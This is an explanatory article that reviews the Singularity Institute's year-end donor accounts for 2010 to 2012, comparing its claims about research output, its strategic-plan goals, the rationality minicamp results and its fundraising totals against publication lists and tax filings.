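# The Singularity Institute's progress summaries, 2010–2012: what they reported and how the reports hold up

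## The Institute and its year-end accounts for 2010, 2011 and 2012

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that worked on the risks of machines more intelligent than people. The artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000. It later shortened its name to the Singularity Institute, and in early 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. From 2010 to 2012 it published research, taught courses in reasoning and ran an annual conference on advanced technology, the Singularity Summit. It relied on donors and reported to them each December on its work that year.

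### Purpose, staff and leadership

Michael Vassar, the Singularity Institute's president, explained the reasoning behind its work in a letter at the front of its *Strategic Plan* (2011). He argued that machines surpass people at something new every year, and that once they surpass people at designing AI, they could repeatedly improve their own intelligence and quickly far exceed human ability. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". The outcome would then depend on the machines' goals. The Institute used the term Friendly AI for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and it wanted the theory of such a system to exist before anyone built one.

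The Institute's official purpose had widened since its founding. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which Issa Rice began, reproduces the statements of purpose from the Institute's tax returns. In 2000 the purpose was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. By 2010 it was to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, to foster a community of researchers, and "to otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". The last clause is broad enough to cover almost anything in the three accounts, from a conference to a summer camp.

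The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed people at the Institute in February 2011 and noted four full-time employees, on salaries between about $36,000 and $80,000 a year, plus a changing group of visiting fellows who received room and board. By December the Institute had seven staff. Luke Muehlhauser was executive director, Amy Willey ran operations and organised the Summit, Louie Helm raised funds and Michael Anissimov handled the media. The other three, Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, were researchers, but Yudkowsky and Salamon were also writing a curriculum for a planned organisation that would teach rationality. The Institute therefore had little full-time research, although research was its first purpose.

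Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, having arrived as an intern that April. Vassar, who had been president since February 2009, had moved on that autumn to help found a personalised-medicine company. He gave up the title of president only in January 2012, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), and he stayed on the board. A reader of LessWrong, the online forum on rationality that the Institute maintained, asked whether so many changes were a sign of instability. Muehlhauser answered that question first in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), beginning with the departure of Jasen Murray, who had run the visiting fellows programme until the end of the summer.

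A year later, in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser thanked Vassar above all for turning a set of internet discussions into what he called a "street-level movement". Shulman, Willey and Murray all came to the Institute from a group that Vassar had started in New York in 2006 and 2007. Vassar then launched the visiting fellows programme in California with Salamon and Shulman, and it produced more staff and supporters. Muehlhauser also credited Vassar with the growth of the Summit and with ties to academics such as the philosopher David Chalmers. He named no research that the Institute had done under Vassar, which is striking even for a letter of thanks.

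### Appeals in place of an annual report

All three year-end accounts were part of fundraising appeals. In December 2010 the Institute announced a matching challenge, in which large donors promised to match other gifts up to a total of $125,000. The 2011 account accompanied an ordinary appeal for $100,000, and the 2012 account came with another match, of up to $115,000. Staff therefore chose the items with donors in mind, and they had no reason to list what had gone badly. The Institute published the accounts on its own website, and staff reposted the later two on LessWrong, where readers could question them.

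MIRI has replaced its old name with its present one in the copies of these posts on its website. The 2011 appeal survives in both forms. MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) keeps "Singularity Institute" in only one line, about research associates, and lists an "Intelligence Explosion FAQ" among the year's publications. The copy that Louie Helm posted on LessWrong, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*, keeps the original name throughout, lists a "Singularity FAQ" instead, and ends with a quotation from the donor Jaan Tallinn. The lists of accomplishments and plans otherwise match.

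Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) that he and Anissimov had begun work on the design and content of a formal annual report. He conceded that the Institute had not "done a good job of communicating our progress to our supporters". In January staff were still working on what they called "our first annual report", and Anissimov was still working on it in MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, May 2012* (2012). The July 2012 newsletter from MIRI (2012) has a long list of the past year's achievements, including a new web page with tax returns and policies, but no annual report. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page has tax returns back to 2000 and accountants' reports from 2012 onward, but no annual report for 2011 or 2012. The Institute very likely dropped the project, and the appeals remained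 the nearest thing to a yearly report that its donors received.

### December 2010: fellows, talks and a book draft

Anissimov's account for 2010 is the shortest of the three, a single paragraph in MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*. Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile app start-up, put up the matching money. Before summarizing the year, Anissimov addressed readers interested in "optimal philanthropy", the effort to do the most good per dollar, and argued that work on the intelligence explosion offered them an extraordinary chance to do it.

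The next item was the visiting fellows programme, in which fellows ranging from undergraduates to people with doctorates spent two or three months at a time on questions about the foundations of AI. A "resident faculty", which had grown from three researchers to as many as four, worked on longer projects: AI research, a literature review and a book on rationality, whose first draft was just complete. Researchers and representatives of the Institute had given over a dozen presentations at half a dozen conferences. The Summit, held in San Francisco that August, had 22 speakers and over 600 attendees.

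Anissimov did not name any research papers or say how many there had been, although the strategic plan of August 2011 lists two works from 2010 among the Institute's key achievements. One is about "basic AI drives", tendencies such as self-preservation that an AI might develop under many different goals. The other is about timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of rational choice, in which an agent reasons as if it were choosing the output of a computation that other agents may also be running or predicting. These would seem natural things for an organisation with a research mission to show donors, but Anissimov wrote about the fellows and the conference instead. He also listed no plans for 2011, and referred readers who wanted more detail to a separate overview of the organisation.

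GiveWell's interview notes from two months later suggest how the Institute saw its activities. They list "evangelism" as one purpose, which meant interesting more people in the subject so that a Friendly AI team could later form. Vassar also wanted to organise capable people to work on important problems outside AI.

### December 2011: "our biggest year yet"

The Institute reported on 2011 twice within the month. Anissimov posted a short update on 11 December, mostly about people. He explained Vassar's departure, named the seven staff and described each person's work. Staff now kept work logs and regularly ate dinner together. The Institute had a growing group of unpaid research associates and several papers in progress, and it hoped to spin off its rationality teaching the following year. Anissimov also promised that it would communicate better and publish research more often.

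Readers on LessWrong wanted more. One asked for the papers' topics and completion dates, and for an explanation of how they would contribute to Friendly AI. Another said that, judging by the update, the Institute's main objective was to grow.

In the appeal, which followed at the end of the month, the Institute claimed that "2011 was our biggest year yet". In a mid-2011 appeal, it had already called the preceding year and a half its biggest ever. The list of accomplishments opens with the Summit in New York, which more than 900 people attended. Its speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the economist Tyler Cowen, the investor Peter Thiel, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ken Jennings, a champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Next on the list are a smaller Summit in Salt Lake City, a one-week "minicamp" and a ten-week "boot camp" on rationality. The research associates programme, new that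 year, had seven members. The Institute had also published its FAQ and two introductory websites.

The sixth of the eight items covers research output: three chapters for *The Singularity Hypothesis*, a forthcoming volume from the academic publisher Springer, and "four other research papers". The Institute said it "wrote" these, which was generous. According to the progress reports for both December and January, Muehlhauser and Salamon were still writing one of the chapters, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". The book did not come out until April 2013. The last two items are projects the Institute had begun: a new website and an outline of open research problems.

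Helm's post then gives six plans for 2012:

- hold the Summit in San Francisco
- build a simpler website, with planning and policy documents, to make the organisation more transparent
- publish a document of open research problems so that outsiders could contribute
- add skilled researchers to the research associates programme
- publish a well-researched case for reducing existential risk, meaning risk to the survival of humanity, as optimal philanthropy
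- find new sources of money through targeted grants and an affinity credit card

One sympathetic commenter on Helm's post thought that this list undersold the Institute. The commenter said that the Summit roughly paid for itself, so a further donation would not decide whether it took place, and that a website redesign was hardly exciting enough to be listed second. The commenter thought only the document on open problems was a good item, and wanted an argument that the Institute was the best use of a charitable dollar, including what the researchers were working on and why those were the right problems. The objection is fair, because a donor cannot tell from a list of activities what an extra gift would buy.

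Muehlhauser came closer to an answer in January 2012, when he held a second public question-and-answer session and a reader pressed him for examples of research progress. He offered six:

- The Institute had made much progress on strategy, especially on differential technological development, the question of which technologies should come before which others.
- A mailing list on decision theory had advanced the study of updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory picks the best overall policy for all the situations it might face, and does not recalculate after each new observation.
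- Muehlhauser had begun to write up the sub-problems of the field.
- There was progress on value loading, the problem of getting the intended goals into an AI, and the research associate Daniel Dewey had a paper on it in preparation.
- On reflectivity, which concerns how an AI can reason reliably about itself and its own modifications, the progress consisted of many potential solutions that would probably fail. Muehlhauser added a smiley.
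- Recent work in the neuroscience of decisions had helped with preference extraction, the attempt to work out what people want.

Muehlhauser then said that more of the Institute's work had gone into building a movement than into cutting-edge research. He argued that three researchers could achieve more by creating a platform on which twenty could work than by doing the research alone. He was not sure when the balance would shift, and said it depended partly on money, because people who could write introductory papers for an academic audience cost less than people who could solve problems in decision theory or design a safe AI.

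This exchange is more informative about research than either December post because it covers failures and gives a reason for the Institute's priorities that a reader could dispute. That reason has an obvious weakness, though, because a platform-building phase with no stated threshold for completion can continue indefinitely.

### December 2012: the pivot to research

Eleven months later, in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the organisation had largely concentrated on movement-building for twelve years and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He said the community had become large enough to contain qualified researchers whom the Institute could hire if it had the money. The Institute was also giving up two of its largest outreach activities. Singularity University, a separate organisation, had bought the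 Summit, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which the Institute had set up and spun off during the year, had taken over the rationality courses. In 2013 a "much larger share" of the funds the Institute raised would go to research.

The order of the accomplishments changed accordingly. The December 2012 appeal, which MIRI still hosts, lists a mathematics workshop first and the Summit second. At the workshop, held in Berkeley from 11 to 17 November, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on one open problem in Friendly AI, mostly to learn how large such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. The Institute had expected only a small chance of a significant result. The participants believed they had one, and estimated that it would be worth one to three papers if published. Donors could not check that estimate because the details had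 not yet been released.

The main figure for 2012, alongside the workshop, was 11 new research publications. If these are among the "30+" papers that Muehlhauser claimed for the Institute's whole history, roughly a third of its output dated from one year. He went further in the January newsletter, writing that the Institute had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. He qualified this in the same sentence, noting that some papers due in 2012 had slipped to 2013 and were available only as preprints.

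According to the rest of the list, CFAR had run five workshops, including one for entrepreneurs and one for mathematically gifted school students, and had released an early version of a smartphone game about judging one's own certainty. Yudkowsky had published the first 12 posts of a series on epistemology, intended as groundwork for a later series on open problems in Friendly AI. The Institute had hired two researchers, Kaj Sotala and Alex Altair. The list also includes a redesigned website, a platform for volunteers, a press kit and a claim that the Institute had met most of the goals in its strategic plan. The Summit entry lists speakers, including Kurzweil and the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, but not attendance.

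In the coming months, the Institute planned to change its name, as the sale of the Summit required, and to launch another website. Yudkowsky would publish his series on open problems. Three ebooks would collect older writings, and several papers would appear, including a survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk and a short technical introduction to timeless decision theory. The most ambitious plan was to set up what a Friendly AI team would need and to "try hard" to recruit enough mathematicians to start one.

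A year later, in the Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser estimated that the organisation had produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all twelve previous years together. He defined such research narrowly, as roughly what Yudkowsky would count. The body of technical work in December 2012 must therefore have been small. Much of the "research" in the earlier totals was other work, such as forecasting, strategy and surveys.

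### Counting events, papers and people

The three accounts have few measures in common, which makes it hard to follow any one of them from year to year.

| | December 2010 | December 2011 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendance | over 600 | more than 900 | not given |
| Research output | book draft; no papers listed | three chapters and four papers | 11 publications; one workshop result |
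| Conference talks by staff and representatives | over a dozen | not given | not given |
| Researchers | up to four resident faculty | seven research associates | two new hires |
| Rationality training | not given | two camps | five CFAR workshops |
| Plans | none listed | six | five |

Summit attendance looks like the most reliable series, but even its trend depends on the starting year. The audience grew by about half from 2010 to 2011, but the 2010 Summit was in San Francisco and the 2011 Summit was in New York. David Orban's review, reprinted in *Singularity Summit 2009*, reported that the 2009 Summit, also in New York, drew over 800 people. Growth between the two New York events was closer to an eighth. Vassar's letter in the strategic plan put the usual attendance at "about 1,000", which is higher than any of these figures.

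The paper totals for 2011 and 2012, seven and 11, are not directly comparable, because the first includes chapters still in draft and the second counts publications. A year's total is also a poor guide to that year's work. Muehlhauser noted in the December 2011 progress report that most of the Institute's research took one to three years to become a published paper, if it ever did.

A yearly count of papers also doesn't measure their quality, since a flawed paper adds as much to the total as a sound one. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sotala published a study of 257 predictions about AI. They reported that forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever decade they were writing in, and that experts did no better than non-experts. The Singularity Institute covered the paper at length in its December 2012 newsletter. That write-up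 now carries a notice that the findings rest on an error in the dataset.

None of the three accounts includes any measure of whether the Institute was closer to its goal. Donors could not learn from them whether other researchers used the papers, what became of the visiting fellows, or how the money was divided between research and outreach. Without a starting figure for that division, donors could not check the promise of a "much larger share" for research in 2013.

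In the operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser acknowledged that the organisation had not yet found quantitative measures that did "a decent job of tracking what we actually care about", so his review would be mostly qualitative. He blamed the difficulty of the goals, a shortage of executive time and his own failure to set deadlines for developing such measures. He said he had set none partly because the task felt too abstract for a deadline.

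## What was planned and what was delivered

Donors had no agreed measure of the Institute's progress, but they could check whether it did what it said it would. The Institute published several lists of planned work from 2010 onward, and its staff later publicly reviewed two of them.

### The papers of the 2010 Research Challenge

The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge was a fundraiser with a list of projects, most of them academic papers. Khan (2010) relayed the Institute's final appeal in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*. The Institute was then $11,840 short of its goal of $100,000 in matched gifts by the end of February.

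In June 2011 someone on LessWrong asked what had become of the papers. The reply was almost certainly by Shulman, because it mentions the writer's own papers with Anders Sandberg and with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and MIRI's publication list has Shulman as a coauthor of both men. The writer admitted to "substantial planning fallacy", the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. The Institute had expected the visiting fellows programme and similar schemes to easily get skilled people to make progress on the papers. Versions of many eventually existed, "but with great delays".

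| Planned paper | Status in June 2011 |
|---|---|
| Containing a superintelligence | accepted by a conference that was later cancelled; a book chapter by Daniel Dewey probably also accepted |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software) and AI | late; presented at three venues and submitted to a journal |
| Collective action problems and AI risk | submitted as a book chapter |
| AI risk as philanthropy | never delivered by its outside author; unfinished by a second |
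| The coherence of human goals | presented at a conference in 2010 |
| The economics of software minds | presented at a conference in 2010; no journal article yet |

Sixteen months after the fundraiser closed, two of the six papers had reached an academic conference in finished form and none had reached a journal. This was partly bad luck. The conference was cancelled, and the journal *Minds and Machines* dropped the special issue that two older papers were meant for. Staff had also written papers that were not on the list, including one by Bostrom and Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI. Only two papers received earmarked money, because most donors preferred to give to general funds.

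Few of the remaining papers appeared later. Dewey's chapter and the collective action paper were written for the book *The Singularity Hypothesis*, but MIRI's publication list includes neither. The list does include a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman on races to develop AI, which may have grown out of the collective action paper. Shulman's 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* is the one he wrote with Bostrom, which was never part of the Challenge. The December 2011 appeal promised the philanthropy paper again, but the list has no title from 2011 to 2013 that mentions philanthropy.

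Shulman was harshest about communication. The Institute had planned a system for reporting to donors on these projects, and its delivery had "failed badly".

### Monthly reports from January 2012

Muehlhauser tried again seven months later with a series of monthly progress reports, which MIRI still hosts. He opened the first with a comment he said he often heard from supporters: the Institute had smart people and an important mission, but "what exactly are they doing these days?" He described the reports as the latest step in an effort that already included his two question-and-answer sessions and a list of open research problems.

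The first report covers December 2011 under 17 headings, two of them about research, and is much more detailed than any year-end account. It says that Shulman was writing about arms races with Armstrong, that Helm had finished a donor database, and that Jesse Liptrap, a long-time supporter, was training as treasurer so that someone outside the staff would watch the finances. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012) also reports a $20,000 grant to the philosopher Rachael Briggs for a paper on timeless decision theory, and a plan to move most working hours from core staff to remote contractors and volunteers.

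The monthly reports are still lists of activities, with few deadlines, but together they let a reader follow a project from month to month. In the first report, for example, Muehlhauser expected the rationality organisation to launch late in 2012 or early in 2013. By July 2012 it had a name, tax-exempt status and a programme of retreats, so it was ahead of schedule. The Briggs grant delivered less than planned, since MIRI's publication list has no paper by Briggs. A newsletter replaced the monthly reports that summer, and Timelines dates its first issue to 6 August.

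### The strategic plan and the review of July 2012

The Institute released its strategic plan on 26 August 2011. *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the announcement, credits Helm and Muehlhauser in particular and describes the plan as part of a wider effort at transparency. The plan set out 20 numbered goals under three strategies: solving research problems, mobilising people and money, and improving the organisation. It gave no dates, but it described what the Institute could do at different levels of funding. If donations held steady, Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and return to Friendly AI research, and the Institute would invite four to eight more research associates. With another $500,000, it would hire two full-time researchers, run a summer programme for mathematically gifted young people and offer large prizes for solving important problems.

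On 16 July 2012 Muehlhauser reviewed each of the 20 goals on LessWrong. He recalled hoping that the Institute would meet most of them by the end of 2012, though he had also thought it right to list more than it could accomplish. He did not count how many had been met, but his comments are specific enough for a reader to do so. The table below treats a goal as met if he reported the main task done, even if he had dropped a subgoal. A goal is partly met if he described real progress but a substantial piece was missing or still under way, and unmet if he said that the Institute had done little or had not yet tried.

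| Strategy | Met (12) | Partly met (4) | Unmet (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve research problems | recruit researchers | clarify the open problems | solve problems in Friendly AI theory; estimate AI risk |
| Mobilise people and money | run the Summit; make use of LessWrong; publish academic work; build ties with allied communities; expand volunteering; improve the websites; improve relations with donors | none | apply for grants; reach the public through media and books |
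| Improve the organisation | start a rationality organisation; secure lines of credit; earn a safe return on reserves; advertise jobs | financial transparency; orientation for new staff; standards for staff | none |

If a goal counted as met only when every subgoal succeeded, three goals would move from met to partly met. The plan listed five recruitment methods, but Muehlhauser thought only one was worth using with the funding the Institute had then. Funding for a European event fell through, so the Summit did not expand abroad. The website goal included articles for other sites and high-quality videos, and the Institute produced neither. Under this stricter rule, nine goals were met, seven partly met and four unmet.

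Either way, the Institute did best at running itself and attracting people, and worst at research, the first of its three strategies. It missed two of its four research goals, and the only one it had clearly met was to recruit people who might do the research. In the third group of goals, even the partial successes were substantial. The Institute had completed six of nine steps towards financial transparency, including policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowers. It still lacked an independent audit and needed a professional bookkeeper before it could have one.

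Muehlhauser gave three main explanations. He said he had never planned to have researchers solving Friendly AI problems by the end of 2012, because that was a longer-term goal. A lack of money had held back the estimates of AI risk, and he would have liked to hire a researcher to continue them. The Institute as a whole was "a bit behind" where he had hoped, largely because it had put so much effort into CFAR.

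The first explanation is plausible. The plan's top priority for 2011 and 2012 was "public-facing research", meant to make the case to outsiders and improve the Institute's credibility, and nobody promised to solve a problem by a given date. The third explanation fits the staffing at the end of 2011, when two of the Institute's three researchers were writing the rationality curriculum. But it also means the research goals slipped partly by choice, not only because donors gave too little. Muehlhauser defended that choice as a way of trimming the Institute down to a Friendly AI research organisation, which is roughly what it became in 2013.

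Muehlhauser also said that the Institute had been "in pretty bad shape" when he and Helm arrived as interns in April 2011, and that he had spent much of his time on repairs that donors found unexciting. Readers mostly responded well to the review. One compared it with the 2010 Challenge and thought Muehlhauser was turning the organisation around. Another asked for an analysis of what could go wrong in the coming year and how likely each failure was.

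The summaries for donors were more favorable than the review. In its newsletter of 6 August, three weeks after the review, MIRI told subscribers that it had achieved "most of the near-term goals" in the plan. By December MIRI had dropped "near-term", and its *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) lists "achieved most of the goals" among the year's accomplishments. The statement is literally true on the more generous count of 12 goals out of 20, and by then work had also begun at the November workshop on one of the unmet research goals. But the statement gives a line of credit the same weight as the theory of Friendly AI, and a donor who read only the appeal would not have known which goals were unmet.

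The January 2013 newsletter has a similar problem with dates. It dates MIRI's first comprehensive donor database and $40,000 a month of free advertising from Google to 2012, but according to the first progress report, both were in place by December 2011. Muehlhauser was looking back on a little over a year as director, so he may have counted his first weeks as part of 2012.

### Two promises followed through

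The list of open problems in Friendly AI mattered more than most of the Institute's promises, because outsiders could not contribute to the research until they knew what the problems were. The Institute promised the list in its mid-2011 appeal, made it the first goal of its strategic plan in August, and promised it again in December.

That same month Muehlhauser published *So you want to save the world* on LessWrong, a guide for people who might work on the problems. In his July 2012 review he said that the guide had met the goal "to some degree" and that Yudkowsky would do more in a series of posts, "Open Problems in Friendly AI", due to begin in late August. In late September a reader asked whether the series was still in development. By December Yudkowsky had published only the groundwork for it.

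It was still on his to-do list ten months later. In October 2013 he and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Karnofsky and two other critics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says his next task is to describe "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible", perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

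Some of the material had appeared in other forms by then. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff circulated a technical draft on "tiling agents", about how an AI that relies on mathematical proof could trust a successor that reasons the same way. On MIRI's publication list, the first full statement of the research problems appears to be a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which began as a report in 2014. Outsiders therefore waited about three years for what the Institute had planned to publish within one, although they had Muehlhauser's informal guide in the meantime.

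According to Timelines, Yudkowsky was already hoping to write a book on rationality in 2003, as a way of attracting very good programmers. He spent the years to 2009 writing the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on rationality, and at the end of 2010 the Institute told donors that a first draft of the book was complete. A year later it reported that he had finished a proposal for a first volume, *The Science of Changing Your Mind*, which was "already mostly written", and that staff were looking for an agent.

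In July 2012 the books were on hold. The Institute had put a writer with a best-selling science book on retainer to attempt them that autumn. One commenter was glad that this would take pressure off Yudkowsky, while another called it the one really disappointing part of the review. In its December 2012 appeal, the Institute did not mention the books. It promised an ebook of the Sequences, which was a different project because those posts already existed.

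*Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an edited collection of the Sequences, finally appeared in 2015, about two years later than promised in December 2012. *The Science of Changing Your Mind* is not among the books on MIRI's publication list, and the Institute very probably never published it. The delay also affected more than the book, because the strategic plan had Yudkowsky finishing the books before he returned to Friendly AI.

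The Institute did better on other promises from the same appeal. It changed its name and launched its new website within three months. The other two ebooks, Muehlhauser's introduction to the intelligence explosion and a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, were out by September 2013, and the survey of responses to catastrophic risk appeared as a technical report that year. The Institute was generally reliable at finishing or repackaging existing work, and much less so when Yudkowsky had to write something new.

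### Counting the publications

In his July 2012 review, Muehlhauser claimed that the Institute already had more peer-reviewed publications that year than in all past years combined. Readers can check this claim, and the December total of 11 new publications, against MIRI's current publication list.

| Type of publication | Before 2012 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 0 | 3 |
| Book chapters | 3 | 0 |
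| Papers in conference proceedings | 9 | 3 |
| Papers presented at a conference only | 2 | 0 |
| Working papers and preprints | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 8 |

The overall total of 31 fits the "30+" papers in the December 2012 appeal, so the list is probably close to the one the Institute was using. For 2012, though, it has eight items rather than 11. The three chapters in the Springer volume would make up the difference, but the Institute had already counted them as 2011 work. It may have counted them twice, or included other papers then available as preprints. One of the eight is a bibliography and another is a report on a workshop held after the 2011 Summit.

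The claim about peer review is correct if only journal articles count, since the Institute had three in 2012 and none in earlier years. But conferences and academic publishers commonly review papers too, and if those papers are included, the Institute had six publications in 2012 and at least 12 in earlier years. Muehlhauser noted that some work had slipped to 2013, but adding the three chapters and one journal article that the list dates to that year would only bring the 2012 total to ten. Publishing in journals was an improvement, and the Institute could have claimed that instead.

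The three journal articles are about what evolution implies for the difficulty of building AI, the advantages digital minds would have over people, and the merging of minds through brain uploading. A fourth paper, in conference proceedings, is the study of AI predictions with the faulty dataset. Only Bill Hibbard's two conference papers are about how to design an AI that behaves safely, a subject closer to the Institute's stated purpose.

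### Was the Rationality Minicamp "wildly successful"?

The rationality courses were harder to assess, because confirming that a camp took place doesn't show that it improved anyone's reasoning. In its mid-2011 appeal, the Institute said it had held a "wildly successful Rationality Minicamp". A commenter on LessWrong replied that the only support anyone had offered for this was the Institute's word and a few participants' reports, and asked, "If it actually were a failure, how would we know?" The comment became the most highly rated on the subject.

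Anna Salamon, who had helped run the camp, responded with figures from an anonymous survey on its last day. Participants answered on a scale from zero to ten:

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Will your life go significantly differently? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |

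Salamon also described a better test, a long survey about income, happiness, anxiety and relationships that participants and a comparison group had filled in and would repeat after a year. The comparison group was made up of applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not the second. A reader objected that the people chosen for the camp might have done better anyway, and Salamon agreed that this was a weakness. The staff had considered choosing participants at random, but for the first camp they preferred to admit the 25 people they most wanted. They had noted which rejected applicants came closest to being admitted, which would allow a somewhat fairer comparison.

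Other readers doubted that the exit survey could show much. In the discussion under *Mini-camp was indeed awesome, and so was Luke (just add Bayes)*, a commenter distinguished the claim that people loved the camp from the claim that it had a real long-term effect. The survey plainly supported the first, but it would support the second only if effective camps were much more likely than ineffective ones to get glowing reviews. Almost all self-help camps get such reviews, as do Christian retreats. For example, if one camp in ten had a lasting effect, and 95% of the effective camps and 90% of the others received glowing reviews, such a review would raise the probability of a lasting effect from 10% to only about 10.5%.

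Some evidence was more concrete. One participant reported using an estimation technique from the camp when deciding to finish school early, and saving over $1,000 that summer by negotiating. But a former visiting fellow had also expected the visiting fellows programme to change their life, and most of the effects had faded within months.

Salamon partly conceded the point about wording. She said she had meant "success" in the sense of a successful party or conference, and that it would be "a weird call" to conclude from these data that the camp had created new super-rationalists. Donors were likely to read "wildly successful" as a much larger claim.

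The Institute nevertheless repeated the same figures in *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (Salamon, 2012) to advertise three new camps at $650 or $1,500 a place. When readers asked for negative comments too, Salamon posted the participants' complaints from the survey. She also told anyone who wanted proof that the camps changed lives to wait for a later year, and said the organisers might never manage to produce it. The one-year comparison was due in summer 2012. That December's list of accomplishments includes CFAR's five workshops but no result from the comparison.

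## Fundraising claims compared with the tax filings

Donors could check much of what the Institute told them about money. Like other US nonprofits, it filed a public financial return, Form 990, each year. It also announced its fundraising drives publicly, usually with a target and a deadline.

### Six drives and their matched totals

The Institute ran at least six drives between early 2010 and January 2013, and offered to match donors' gifts in all but one.

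| Drive | Deadline | Target for donors | Reported progress or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 Research Challenge | end of February 2010 | $100,000 | met on 28 February |
| Tallinn-Evans Challenge | 20 January 2011 | $125,000 | met; $250,000 with the match |
| Summer 2011 challenge | 31 August 2011 | $125,000 | up to $250,000 sought |
| Winter 2011–12 appeal (no match) | around the end of 2011 | $100,000 | about 20% filled in late December |
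| Summer 2012 challenge | end of July 2012 | $150,000 | met on 29 July; $300,000 with the match |
| Winter 2012–13 challenge | 5 January 2013, later 20 January | $115,000 | met; $230,000 with the match |

MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) announced the first success without doubling the figure. From the Tallinn-Evans Challenge onward, the Institute usually led with the doubled figure. In MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), for example, Muehlhauser thanked readers for passing a $300,000 goal, although the target for ordinary donors had been $150,000.

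The last drive needed extra time. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute gave the deadline as 5 January, but MIRI's January newsletter gave it as 20 January and reported $93,000 raised so far. The remaining $22,000 arrived by the new deadline. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) says that the drive ran for 45 days but does not mention that it was originally planned for about 30.

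A doubled total is a fair measure of how much money came in, provided that everyone pays, but it does not show how much the match added, because some of the donors and backers would have given anyway. Suppose that without a match the backers of a $125,000 challenge would have given $100,000, and other donors another $100,000. The Institute would still report $250,000, but the challenge would have brought in only $50,000 of new money. Donors may also give earlier than they had planned, in which case the next drive raises less.

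The lists of backers suggest that much of the matching money was not new. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) names 19 backers, including Louie Helm, who was on the Institute's staff. Six of the eight backers of the winter 2012–13 match were on that list. Repeat backers were committed supporters who would probably have given something without a challenge.

A little evidence points the other way. One donor to the summer 2011 challenge reported giving $2,000 on top of a usual annual donation, and was pleased that the group of sponsors was so broad. Another complained that phrases like "Now is your chance" created an artificial sense of urgency, but still donated.

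Small gifts also helped the Institute keep its status as a public charity, which required it to draw enough of its income from the public, preferably a third and at least a tenth. Anything one person gave beyond 2% of the charity's total support over four years did not count toward that share. If the total were $2.5 million, for example, only the first $50,000 from any one donor would count. The Institute told donors that it was running short of public support, and that small gifts allowed it to accept more from its major supporters. A match that drew in many small donors could therefore be useful even if the backers would have given the same amount without it.

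A matched total also includes money that backers have only promised. One pledge of $46,000 from 2012 reportedly went unpaid.

### The "biggest year yet" in the accounts

The Form 990 gives totals for calendar years, regardless of when the drives ran. The figures below come from the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
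|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 |
| Programme revenue | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 |
| Asset sales | $0 | $0 | $332,324 |
| Total revenue | $914,898 | $946,356 | $1,633,946 |
| Expenses | $644,669 | $955,744 | $1,314,099 |
| Surplus or deficit | $270,229 | −$9,388 | $319,847 |
| Net assets at year end | $439,831 | $430,443 | $752,290 |

The Institute called 2011 its biggest year yet, which is true of its activity and its spending, which rose by 48%. But contributions fell by 12%, or about $92,000. Total revenue grew by about 3% only because programme revenue, which came mainly from the Summit, rose by about $123,000.

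The Institute's spending rose by $311,000 in 2011, and about $119,000 of the increase went to pay. The summary data do not show how much of the rest went to the Summit, the rationality camps or research.

The fall in contributions may partly reflect timing. The Tallinn-Evans Challenge ran from December 2010 into January 2011, and the filing data do not show when its backers paid. Moving about $46,000 of gifts from 2010 to 2011 would make contributions equal in the two years, but spending rose by almost half in 2011. The slow start of the winter appeal, which Louie Helm advertised as only 20% filled, also suggests that giving was weak.

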